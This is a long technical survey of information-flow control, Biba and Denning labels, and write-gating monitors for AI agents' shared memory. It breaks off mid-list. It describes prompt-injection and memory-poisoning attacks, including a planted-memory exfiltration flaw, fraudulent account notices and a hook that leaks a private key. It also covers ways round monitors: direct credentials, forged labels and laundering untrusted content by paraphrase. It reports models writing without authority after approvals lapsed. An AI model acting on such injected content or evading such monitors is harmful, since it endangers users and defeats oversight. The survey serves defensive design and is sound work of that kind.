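# Information-flow control and reference monitors for what AI agents write to shared state

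## How agents come to share state, and the terms of information-flow control

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with what happens to data after a program has read it. Each piece of data carries a label recording how far to trust it and who may see it. The labels stay with the data as programs copy and combine it, and a checking component blocks any use the labels forbid. The theory dates from the 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers. It is now also used for AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files of widely varying reliability and write down their interpretations for other agents to read.

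### Agents, contexts and shared state

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a web search, a command line or an email client. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a command shell with built-in labelling, describes the usual loop: a program around the model sends it the conversation so far, runs any tool call the model outputs, appends the result and sends the whole conversation again. The text the model receives before each output is its context. A user's instruction and a paragraph from a stranger's web page both enter the context as text, and either can change what the model does next.

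An agent's context is temporary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, calls it volatile working memory and distinguishes it from the durable state that an agent keeps for later. Durable state, such as memory entries, files, summaries and settings, is shared when one agent or session writes it and another reads it.

Suppose an agent reads a document on Monday. The model writes a two-line summary, and a tool call saves it in a memory store. On Thursday, another agent starts a new task with an empty context. A search of the store finds the summary because it resembles the task, and the surrounding program adds it to the context. The second model now has the summary but not the document. If the summary contains an instruction or a wrong number, the agent may act on it, and nothing in Thursday's session looks wrong.

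If an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer can argue for its safety one task at a time, based on a clean prompt, authorised tool calls and good behaviour. Ding and colleagues point out that once state persists, harmful content may already be in the store when a task begins, and filtering the current prompt does nothing about it. An old summary can override fresh evidence just because the search ranks it higher. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI-written software, adds that one manipulation of a shared memory or index can affect several agents as well as later sessions.

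*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS. A single exposure to an untrusted document or website was enough to plant instructions in the app's "Memories" feature, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an outside server.

Shared state can also cause harm without an attacker. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, imagine an agent that serves a research group and records useful methods in a common "playbook". The agent records one member's crystallography settings there. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first member's unpublished research direction.

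### A payment in 200 steps

In this example, a company uses three agents to help pay its suppliers. A researcher gathers facts about vendors, an analyst condenses them, and a payments agent prepares transfers. All three use one store. A single log records events in order from step 1 to step 200, and six of its entries matter here.

| Entry | Step | Content | Origin | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
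| M1 | 20 | The vendor's bank account | A registry | Trusted |
| M2 | 30 | A payment limit | Typed by the user | Trusted |
| M3 | 180 | A note giving a different account | Copied from an inbound email | Untrusted |
| M4 | 184 | The analyst's summary | M1 and M3 | Depends on its inputs |
| M5 | 190 | A payment plan | M2 and M4 | Depends on its inputs |
| M6 | 192 | An office address | Typed by the user straight into the store | Trusted |

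M3 may be an honest notice that the vendor has changed banks, or it may be fraud, and the wording could be identical in both cases. M4 combines the registry's account with the email's, and M5 builds on M4, so the email can influence the payment plan even if the payments agent never opens it. M6 comes later but does not derive from the email, so a crude rule such as "distrust everything after step 180" would discard a good address. At step 195 an agent sends the vendor an email, which cannot be recalled.

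### The reference monitor

The component that does the checking, the reference monitor, goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the Air Force. Anderson was concerned about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to get around the controls. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, and nobody could verify all of it. He proposed a separate mechanism that checks every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is allowed to do. It also checks the kind of access, since permission to read does not include permission to write.

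Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check provides no assurance if its subjects can alter it. It must run on every access, including those the operating system itself makes. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", which he equated with being capable of proof.

In agent systems, the model takes the place of the malicious user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an arbitrary process, and includes updates to persistent state among the actions that need checking. It argues that security should hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal, so it doesn't need to assume that the model is hostile. The model therefore stays outside the trusted base, which consists of the code, people and channels that must behave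 correctly for the security guarantee to hold.

Anderson's requirement that a monitor be analysable rules out a large language model, since nobody can analyse one to the standard he had in mind. Bhattarai and Vu specify a deterministic checker with no language model in it. The monitor must also check every access, including those made by scripts an agent writes as well as the tool calls it declares. For this reason, *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places its monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and home-made scripts all appear as the same file and network operations. The requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof extends to its records, since an agent could write a line such as "source: verified" in a memory entry. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for policing groups of agents, keeps the history of who saw what at the enforcement layer,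 outside agent memory.

### Labels and how they combine

The analyst may write summaries, and the payments agent may read them. A monitor that checks only those two permissions will allow both steps, so an account number from a stranger's email can reach a payment plan. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, found this gap in the access controls of her day, which checked each access separately and ignored how information could move through a series of permitted accesses.

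Her model has objects that hold information (here, entries and contexts), processes that move it (here, agents) and a set of security classes. Two more ingredients do the work. A flow relation, A → B, states that information in class A may pass into class B. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. An operation that computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and puts it in b is secure only if

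class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

For agents, a convenient class is a label with two parts, a trust level t and a set R of people allowed to read. Combining two labels takes the lower trust level and the readers common to both:

(t₁, R₁) ⊕ (t₂, R₂) = (min(t₁, t₂), R₁ ∩ R₂).

Information may flow from (t, R) to (t′, R′) when t′ ≤ t and R′ ⊆ R, that is, to a place with no more trust and no added readers. Denning draws this order the other way up, with combination as a step upwards, as do Kim and colleagues, but the results are the same. In their example, people A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read anything made from both.

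Denning derived the lattice structure from a consistency requirement. If a program may copy a to b, and b to c, then it must also be allowed to copy a straight to c, or else two permitted copies would add up to a forbidden one. Because the relation is transitive, a monitor can ensure that a whole sequence is permitted by checking each operation separately. Labels can be combined in any order, and reading the same thing twice adds nothing. The monitor can therefore keep one running label per agent instead of replaying the log at every decision. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces such rules inside the operating system, works like this. Its labels only accumulate, and whatever later reads a labelled object inherits them.

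Applying the rule to the six entries makes M4 untrusted, because it combines M1 (trusted) with M3 (untrusted). M5 is two steps removed from the email but is also untrusted, because it combines M2 (trusted) with M4. Both are tainted, meaning they carry a lower trust level because of something an agent read. If the company shares its payment limit only with its own staff, M5 inherits that restriction from M2, so an agent that has read M5 should not pass on what it found there to the vendor at step 195.

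A place can have a fixed label or one that changes with its contents. Denning called these static and dynamic binding. If the store reserves a slot for verified bank accounts and fixes its label at trusted, the monitor must refuse to put M4 there. An ordinary memory entry can accept M4 and take on the untrusted label. Denning allowed the same choice for processes, whose label may come from the owner's clearance or from what the process has read. The second option fits agents well because an agent's context is mostly a record of what it has read.

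Denning distinguishes explicit flows of information from implicit ones, and labelling only the passages that an agent visibly reuses misses the implicit ones. In the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", with b starting at some other value, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. An analyst that reads M3 and then writes "hold this payment" creates a similar flow, because the email caused the new entry even though none of its words appear there. Kim and colleagues therefore require that, before a sensitive action, both the arguments and the whole context in which the model made the request be trusted.

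### Secrecy and integrity

The secrecy half of a label is meant to prevent information from reaching someone who should not have it, as when the vendor learns the payment limit. The integrity half is meant to prevent unreliable information from coming in and changing something that matters, as when the email's account number ends up in a transfer. In the ChatGPT case, integrity failed when untrusted text got into memory, and secrecy then failed when private conversations got out.

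Early military work concentrated on secrecy. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addressed integrity and showed that one scale cannot serve both purposes. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so nearly everyone should have access, but emergency logistics depend on it, so hardly anyone should be able to edit it. A high secrecy level would shut out the readers, and a low one would not prevent tampering. M1 raises the same problem because it is an account number that is not very secret but that a thief would want to change.

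Integrity in Biba's sense is narrower than truth. Biba assumed that someone had checked a system at the outset, and he asked how to prevent improper changes after that. Similarly, "trusted" describes M1's source, the registry, which may still be wrong.

Confidentiality and integrity also differ in what a program must read to violate them. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's work, notes that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. This matters for language models because a model with only trusted text in its context can still invent an account number, and a label computed purely from what it read would mark the result as trusted. Tracking sources catches data contaminated by untrusted input but not data the model made up, so the system must always place some trust in the writer.

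### Biba's rules

Biba assigned an integrity level to every subject (an active program, here an agent) and every object (here an entry), and then compared several policies. The one that agent designers have mostly picked up is the low-water mark, under which reading lowers the reader. After subject s reads object o,

level(s) becomes min(level(s), level(o)).

A subject that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. It may then write to objects and call on other subjects only at or below its current level.

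The guarantee holds for any chain in which one subject reads o₁ and writes o₂, the next reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. Reading oₖ leaves the reader's level at or below level(oₖ), and the write to oₖ₊₁ succeeds only if level(oₖ₊₁) is no higher than the reader's level. Hence level(oₖ₊₁) ≤ level(oₖ) at every link, and the last object's level cannot exceed the first's. No chain of agents, however long, can therefore carry the email's content into an entry that the monitor labels as trusted. For example, if the analyst tried to "correct" M1 at step 185, the monitor would block the write.

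Biba wrote of the policy's "rather disagreeable behavior". A subject's level can only fall, so one careless read may bar a program from writing to objects it needs, and the only remedy he saw was to restart the subject. Agents read far less selectively than the programs he had in mind. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, warns that combining labels over an entire session soon yields "untrusted and secret" for everything and leaves most memory unusable. This problem, called label creep, is the main practical objection to information-flow control. *AgentKernel* labels individual memory items to avoid it.

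Biba's alternatives have different drawbacks. Strict integrity forbids the analyst from reading M3, so the analyst keeps its level. That is simple, but useless to a company that needs somebody to deal with its email. The ring policy fixes all levels, lets subjects read anything and blocks only direct writes upwards. A trusted analyst could then read M3 and copy M3's account number into M1, and Biba left it to the program to validate what it had read. This looks like the worst fit for a language model, which, as Hempel and colleagues note, does not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

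He considered another variant, in which a write goes through and the written object's level drops to match the writer's. He rejected it because it makes improper changes apparent without preventing them, and because every object may eventually drop to the lowest level. These objections are weaker for agent memory, since agents often create new entries and leave the old ones alone. M4 can be labeled untrusted from the start while M1 stays unchanged. The objections apply in full when an agent overwrites M1. The lowered label then makes the damage visible, but the registry's number is gone.

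Some current systems use something close to this mixture. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory manager for agents, gives each derived entry the lowest authority among its inputs and identifies the rule as Biba's low-water mark. It also names two complications that older labelled operating systems did not face: an untrusted model produces the derived data, and agents can restore old checkpoints, which may bring back state from before a correction.

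### Deciding without judging the text

The monitor can enforce these rules without inspecting task content, meaning that nobody has to judge what a text means. It needs to know who is writing, which sources have entered that writer's context, and which place the write would change. Bhattarai and Vu compare this with the way a processor looks up whether a page of memory has permission to run, rather than studying the bytes to guess whether they are a program. Likewise, the monitor must learn a text's origin from an authenticated channel, never from its wording, so an email that opens with "Message from the finance director" still counts as an inbound email.

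The same paper supports this with a theorem that if a system separates commands from data by content alone, some attacker-written text will pass for a command with non-zero probability. The proof is only a sketch, and the conclusion is modest, since it also holds for a filter that stops nearly everything. But the theorem does identify a limitation of content filters, which is that their error rate depends on what attackers think of next. The origin of M3, by contrast, stays the same however its author phrases it.

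A monitor that ignores content can block legitimate actions. It will not let a payment depend on M3, for example, even if M3 is true. Hempel and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's working material. Their system decides most actions by source and refers the unclear ones to an "oracle", by default a language model that reads the record of what the agent has done. With the oracle, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time, against 47.0% for an unprotected agent, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the system instead refused every action that the source policy could not approve, attack success was the same within noise, but task completion fell to 42.7%. Because the oracle reads untrusted text, an attacker can target it directly, so Hempel and colleagues keep it out of the trusted base and use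 it only for actions that the policy leaves undecided.

Text labeled untrusted can still be useful. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish influencing a decision from granting authority, where authority is the range of writes and actions that the monitor currently permits. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report without being able to approve who receives it. Likewise, the analyst can tell the user that an email proposes a new bank account, and the user can call the vendor. The monitor blocks the email from leading to a transfer unless someone trusted intervenes. When it succeeds, the protected outcomes are the same whatever the sender wrote at step 180, a property known as noninterference.

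## Putting every write behind one monitor

The label rules apply only to writes that go through the monitor. The monitor would block the analyst from "correcting" M1 at step 185, but an analyst with a command line and the store's database password could change M1 directly. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for Anderson's second requirement, that every access be checked. To achieve it for agent memory, a designer has to find every way to change the store, remove the agents' direct write access, and let only the monitor write.

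Few memory systems start out with every write behind one monitor. Ding and colleagues found that most treat the decision to write as a fixed policy for extracting text. Earlier surveys discuss what to extract and how to rank it, but pay little attention to the idea that an entry should receive its authority and a record of its origin when it is written.

### Finding the write paths

A check on the "save to memory" tool covers only the first row of this table.

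| Write path | Example in the payments store | Why a check on memory calls is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Memory calls | The analyst saves M4 | It is enough, if the agent has no other way to write |
| Automatic summaries | The program around the model condenses a long conversation and stores the result | The model made no tool call |
| Index updates | A background job files M4 under the vendor's name | The job runs after the memory call has finished |
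| Instruction and settings files | An agent edits the standing instructions that every session loads | A file editor makes the change |
| Checkpoint restores | A program returns the store to step 189, bringing back an M3 that somebody had deleted | One operation replaces many entries |
| Deletions | An agent removes M1 | No new content arrives to check |

Deletion needs the same integrity rule as any other write. If an untrusted agent could delete M1, a later search for the vendor's account would find only entries that the email had influenced.

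*MIRIX-2.0* (2026), a memory system run by several cooperating agents, has a separate writer for each type of memory. For two of the types, it also builds a graph index that later searches follow, but only after saving the record to the database. If the graph step fails, the system logs the failure and keeps the record. That order is good for reliability, but one memory then produces two writes at different times, and both need to pass the monitor.

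Some paths change what agents read without changing any entry. The main write path of *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), another memory system, requires an authenticated actor, a policy decision and a durable receipt before a fact enters the store. Other routes into the store are only gradually gaining these requirements. Its developers also found that, without any check or receipt, rewards from past tasks could change how the system ranked memories and a learned prompt could enter the start of a session. In the payments store, ranking M3 above M1 could do nearly as much damage as overwriting M1, so ranking weights and prompt prefixes belong on the list too.

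Human edits also belong behind the monitor. The user typed M6 straight into the store, and the monitor can label it trusted only if the editing screen sends the change through the monitor under the user's own login; otherwise, the row's origin is unknown.

### Taking away the write credentials

An inventory can easily miss something. Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, found that only one of four write routes in a deployed agent reached the common log. Credential separation limits the damage from such gaps. The agent and the program around it hold no password, key or file permission that can change the store, so a write by a forgotten route fails. Only the gate can write, and everything else sends it proposals. It handles each one as follows:

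1. The gate identifies the sender from the authenticated connection and ignores any claim of identity in the text.
2. It looks up the labels of the sender and the target in its own records.
3. It applies the policy and checks any approval the write needs.
4. If the policy allows the write, the gate saves the entry, its label and a log record in one indivisible transaction.
5. If the policy forbids it, the gate logs the refusal and tells the agent why.

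The fourth step has to be atomic because an entry written before its label could briefly be read with no restriction on its use.

The labels and the log sit in storage that only the gate can write to, so they survive the end of a session and apply from the first step of the next one, whether or not they appear in the new model's context. Policy changes need a separate channel that only the operator can use. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for managing long-lived agent state, checks each change against the authority that existed before it, so a write can't authorize itself, for example by adding its author to the list of approved editors. If restores follow the same rule, an old checkpoint can't bring back permissions the operator has since withdrawn.

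A service's own records cannot reveal actions that bypass it, as Salas (2026) showed in *Authority at Commit Time*. In his design, agents propose actions and one service carries them out. When every action went through the service, its records showed 18 commands and the external system showed 18 effects. Salas then added eight actions that used direct credentials. The external system now showed 26 effects, while the service's records still showed 18 commands and looked complete. Comparing those records with an independent journal exposed all eight extra actions within about 130 milliseconds, but by then they had already happened. The test ran on one machine with a journal that was complete by design, so it is weak evidence of how well detection would work in practice.

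A single monitor can also fail. Salas has agents pause when they cannot reach the service, because letting them approve their own work from old data would replace a visible outage with hidden errors.

### What a rejected write leaves behind

*Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* tests whether it is good enough for a gate to save each candidate memory first and remove it if the check fails. Its architecture, Mediated Write-Path, gives the agent's runtime no write capability and sends every candidate memory through one commit gate. The study's criterion is "core non-formation", which means that after a rejection, the store must contain no new row or search index entry, and its version number must not have advanced.

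In 150 attack trials, all 150 rejected writes met this standard. The comparison system, LateGate, applied the same policy but wrote first and rolled back afterwards. Its rollback removed the stored objects, but the version number had already changed, and probes could see the rejected content before the rollback. Another agent reading at that moment could have taken the content into its context, where cleaning the store would not remove it. A gate that checks before it writes should score perfectly, so the trials mainly test whether the implementation matches the design. The LateGate result is more informative because it shows that two systems with identical rules can differ in what they expose.

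Content that the gate keeps out of the store can still reach the agent's next round of reasoning. Without further measures, this happened in 100% of cases. It happened in 0% once the designers tied the gate's verdict to the agent's loop of actions and observations. A company that protects only its database would miss this route, and the analyst could carry on as if the store had accepted its note.

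These results assume correct labels. On the attacks where labels decided the outcome, the researchers randomly made 20% of the labels wrong, and at least 86.7% of trials still met the standard, because random errors often fall where they do no harm. Protection collapsed when an attacker could choose which labels to forge, since the attacker needed to change only the label that mattered.

In another test, the gate committed every harmful text that came from an acceptable source and contained none of its forbidden keywords. The gate therefore filters partly by content, so the 150 successes are not evidence that origin labels work on their own. The test also shows that the gate offers no protection against entries that are each admissible but mislead an agent over time.

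### Where the monitor sits

Designers can place a monitor at the tool gateway, at the store or at the boundary of the machine in which the agent runs.

| Placement | What the monitor sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The name and arguments of each declared tool call | Scripts, shell commands and background jobs |
| Store | Every change to an entry, with the entry's version and label | Other files and messages, and what the writer has read unless another component reports it |
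| Operating-system boundary | File and network operations, whichever program makes them | The purpose of an operation, and anything that stays inside the boundary |

A gateway can apply a precise rule such as "only the user may change a vendor's account", because the tool call names the operation. A monitor at the store can combine its check with the write, but it cannot stop the email at step 195, because sending an email does not change the store.

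Kairos, the virtual-machine monitor by Hempel and colleagues, takes the third position. It gives three guarantees of confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These hold even if the agent is wholly malicious and the monitor's decisions are poor. They depend on the isolation working, the host and the monitor being correct, and the model's supplier not colluding with the attacker.

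The second guarantee lets Kairos postpone difficult decisions. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent records a change to the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the write alone is little evidence of an attack. Kairos puts the file in a copy of the working directory that only the agent can see, and the agent keeps working. When the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key, the policy blocks the transmission, and the decision oracle then has good reason to discard the hook. For network requests, Kairos holds the request and supplies a stand-in reply if the agent doesn't need the real one. If the agent does need it, as when fetching a page, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

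Mediation adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. Holding effects disrupts tasks more than this delay does. In a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success, and those with two or more kept 62%. Kairos can discard a file but cannot remove mentions of it from the model's context, so it has to tell the agent that the write never took effect.

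Kairos counts an agent's own memory as part of the agent, and its prototype mediates the working directory, the network and the terminal but not the rest of the virtual machine's disk. Agents must therefore reach a shared store through one of those three channels for the monitor to check their writes. The published attack results come from benchmarks with simulated tools, which an adapter translated into events for the monitor. They measure the quality of Kairos's decisions but do not test whether data can leave the virtual machine without passing through the monitor.

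Hempel and colleagues describe tool-level and boundary enforcement as complementary. For the payments company, it makes sense to combine a gate at the store, which has access to the entries and their labels, with a machine boundary that prevents the agents from reaching the store any other way.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

A monitor observes one run as it happens and cannot observe its future steps. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* apply his result to Anderson's reference monitor. By that result, a monitor that can only block a run about to break the rules can enforce only safety properties.

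A policy P is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can repair it. Formally, every run σ that violates P has a finite beginning τ such that no continuation of τ satisfies P. "No untrusted write reaches the slot for verified accounts" is a safety property, because the first such write violates it permanently. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on past actions are generally safety properties. Biba's low-water mark is such a rule, since under it, whether a write is allowed depends on what the agent has already read.

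The policy "Every change to a vendor's account comes with a notice to the user" is different because a run doesn't comply just after the change, but will once the notice is sent. A monitor that can only allow or stop actions must either let the change through and risk the run ending before the notice is sent, or refuse the change and block runs that would have complied.

A monitor that can hold actions can do better by suppressing the change until the notice arrives and then releasing both, so nobody outside ever sees one without the other. Theorists model such a monitor as an edit automaton, which can suppress actions and insert them later. Holding and releasing effects lets a monitor enforce strictly more policies than it otherwise could, which Hempel and colleagues cite as a reason for deferring decisions. The larger class includes the infinite renewal properties, under which an endless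 run is acceptable exactly when it has infinitely many acceptable finite beginnings. Each time the run reaches one, the monitor can release whatever it has been holding. In practice, holding works only while the agent can continue without the held action's real result.

Noninterference compares runs in which the email at step 180 has different contents, but a monitor observes only one of those runs. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule on each run, such as the low-water mark, and the designer has to prove separately that the rule guarantees noninterference.

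### Approvals that go stale

The facts behind a decision can change while a write is held. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to spend 1 credit from different accounts. Both checks use a total of 9 and pass, so the team spends 11 credits that day. Because the agents write to different accounts, ordinary protection against conflicting writes does not help. Two payments agents working under the limit in M2 could overspend in the same way.

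Peng and Wu require the outcome to match some order in which actions run one at a time and each permitted action satisfies the policy immediately before it takes effect. Their system locks, reserves or rechecks all the state that the policy reads or that the action reads or changes. In a test of 256 requests designed to force conflicts, it approved 50, the same number as other systems that handled the requests safely, and none of its approvals relied on outdated facts. A simple check followed by a separate write approved 79 on average, with up to 30 approvals in a run relying on outdated facts. Because the test forced conflicts, these figures do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

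Human approvals last longer than automatic checks and have more time to go wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting an approved script before it ran.

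His solution, commit-time authorisation, repeats the check in the same indivisible step as the write. The write needs a live approval, current supporting facts, completed prerequisites, an exact match between the approved action and the actual one, and a path that nobody has cancelled. These must all come from one justification. Suppose the user approves a change to a vendor record at version 7. The record moves to version 8, and the user approves a change to that version but then withdraws the approval. A monitor that checks each item separately finds a live approval (the first) and a current version number (from the second), and wrongly allows the write. The correct condition is that some single justification J passes every check:

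∃J ∀c: J passes check c.

The faulty monitor accepts a different justification for each check instead of requiring one that satisfies them all. A memory gate can use the label a proposal had when the agent submitted it, since nothing the agent reads later can change text it has already sent. The gate needs to recheck the target's label, the policy and any approval at the moment of the write.

Agents cannot be relied on to notice these changes. Santos-Grueiro told five models to carry out a write only while its approval and supporting facts still held, then changed one of these during the task. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A prompt notice cut these counts to 1 and 0, but the smaller Gemma 4 31B still went ahead in 10 runs. The agents could not see some of the changes, so not every failure was due to carelessness. Building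 the check into the write reduced unauthorised writes to zero by construction and added an average delay of under a millisecond.

After refusing a write, Salas's service returns the current state so that the agent can continue, and has it redo only the work that the change affected. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar discipline to memory. Its system hides drafts from other agents by default and rejects a write if a conflicting entry has arrived since the writer began, even when the write comes from a more authoritative source. It also blocks irreversible actions while relevant drafts are pending, so the email at step 195 could not go out until the store had accepted or rejected the claims that the agents were treating as fact.

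## Labelling information by its origin

The forged-label tests in Mediated Write-Path showed that a gate that applies its rules perfectly still makes wrong decisions if its labels are wrong. The monitor therefore bases the initial label for each piece of information on the authenticated channel it arrived through, such as a user's login session, a signed reply from a registry or an inbound mailbox.

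### Assigning the first label

Text that a user types under their own login is trusted. This covers M2 and, if it came through the monitored editing screen, M6.

The monitor itself has to authenticate the user, because the "user" role that a program attaches to a message is weak evidence that the user wrote it. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the program replaces earlier turns with a summary written by a model, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and all of them inserted the summary as a user message.

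They then tested Progent, a system that uses the user's request to work out what an agent may do. The user asked to pay the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different bank account, written as plain data. When Progent worked from the summary, its policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. When it worked from the user's own words, its policy never allowed that payment.

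Their remedy is to label each user turn on arrival. A trusted component attaches a message authentication code, a tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. Progent receives only text with a valid tag. The component also checks that the list of turns is complete and in order, since an attacker could otherwise replay an old instruction or drop a cancellation.

A tool's output is trusted only if the operator has approved the tool and the monitor can authenticate its replies. M1 is trusted because the registry meets both conditions. Authentication shows which service sent a reply, but not who wrote everything in it. For example, an authenticated search engine may return text written by anyone. Fei and colleagues therefore assign trust field by field, so a registry's account number could be trusted while a comment box that vendors fill in could not.

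GitHub's labelling code applies this reasoning to software projects. In a May version documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), files from a public repository are labelled untrusted because anyone may propose changes, and files from a private one are labelled trusted because only collaborators can change them. Issues, the discussion threads attached to a repository, are labelled untrusted in both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a looser rule, under which issues in private repositories are labelled trusted. The choice between these rules depends on who can post issues in the private repository and how far the operator trusts them.

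Outside content, such as web pages and emails like M3, starts as untrusted. An agent's own output, such as M4, takes the combined label of everything the agent had read.

Many tools come with no label. Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents, treats their output as untrusted and public by default, according to its documentation. The earlier launch announcement, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), said that an unlabelled tool counted as trusted and public. The newer default is conservative for integrity but not for secrecy. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the secrecy check will not stop an agent from publishing the salaries.

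Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests the safer guess that anything passed to a tool may come back in its result. The monitor can also treat results as untrusted if the tool reaches the open internet, and as private if it requires a login.

### Reader sets

The channel also determines who may read something. An email's readers are its sender and recipients. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the reader set

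{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it cannot send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out automatically. There is no attacker in this example, and the reply to Marco might not mention sales at all. The monitor doesn't judge the text, so it has to assume that it might.

GitHub's labels mark data from a private repository only as "private". The program running the agent looks up who can read the data when it is about to leave, so the monitor uses the current list of collaborators rather than the list from when the agent read the data.

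### Labels in Microsoft's agent products

Programs also have to pass labels to each other. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Microsoft puts labels in the protocol's metadata field, which holds extra information about calls and results. A label can cover a whole message or one part of it, so a request to post in a Teams channel can be untrusted overall while the text of the post is trusted and restricted to two readers. Tool servers can publish their policies in the same way. Older programs ignore the field, so they keep working but don't enforce the labels.

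Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental enforcement to Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. For servers without labels, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them, but somebody must write a labelling function and choose a policy for each tool. Agent Framework has an enforcement module, FIDES, based on a design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025). Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels of everything the agent has read with what the tool accepts. For example, it can stop an agent from posting a public comment after reading a private file.

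The labelling software is part of the trusted base, because an attacker who can alter it can make it assign false labels. On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Agent Framework package containing code that steals credentials. Microsoft removed access to the project's repository as a precaution and had not confirmed a date for restoring it (Microsoft, 2026).

### How an untrusted origin gets lost

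A correct first label is useful only if it survives what agents do to the content. Laundering is the loss of an untrusted origin when content is rewritten, repeated or summarised. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three ways this can happen, which would look like this in the payments store:

- **Summarising:** The analyst rewrites M3 as "the vendor has changed banks", and the note now reads like the company's own knowledge.
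- **Trusted-tool echo:** An agent passes the email's account number to a trusted internal tool, which repeats it in its reply. The number now seems to come from the tool.
- **Manufactured agreement:** A fraudster sends the same number in several emails, which makes it look well supported.

Louck argues that these methods defeat any defence that bases authority on something they can change, which includes the text and any derivation links the system infers from it. A derivation link records that one entry came from another. Louck's example is MemLineage, a memory monitor in which a language model judges which sources an entry drew on. If the judgement is inconclusive, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted, so a good paraphrase can remove the link. A monitor that logs what each agent read avoids this problem, because rephrasing the result does not change the log.

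Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an item's authority. Let D assign each memory item x a level in the order untrusted < agent < trusted, and let τ be any sequence of the three laundering methods. D is malleable if

D(τ(x)) > D(x) for some x and τ,

and non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and τ.

### Louck's construction

Louck's monitor, TMA-NM, has four mechanisms. When an agent writes an entry, the first mechanism, origin binding, fixes what that entry may be used for based on its origin. Entries from users and trusted tools may be used to trigger actions, and an agent's own notes may be used to inform answers. Outside content has no authority, but an agent may report it with its source.

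The second mechanism, propagation, works like Biba's low-water mark and also covers tools. The monitor cannot inspect a tool's internals, so it labels the result based on the inputs the agent passed in. A trusted tool that receives M3's account number therefore returns a result labelled untrusted. This prevents untrusted data from gaining a trusted label when a tool echoes it.

Elevation, the third, lets outside information affect actions if two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves the specific action. Sources are independent if they have separate identities and administrators and share no upstream data. Extra copies of an email don't count as support, because none of them is trusted. A user's approval is a single-use token tied to the tool, value and amount, so nobody can use it for a different payee.

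The fourth is a log in which each record includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. The log helps auditors but does not block anything.

When an agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, the monitor takes these steps:

1. It identifies the value that matters for security, such as the payee's account number.
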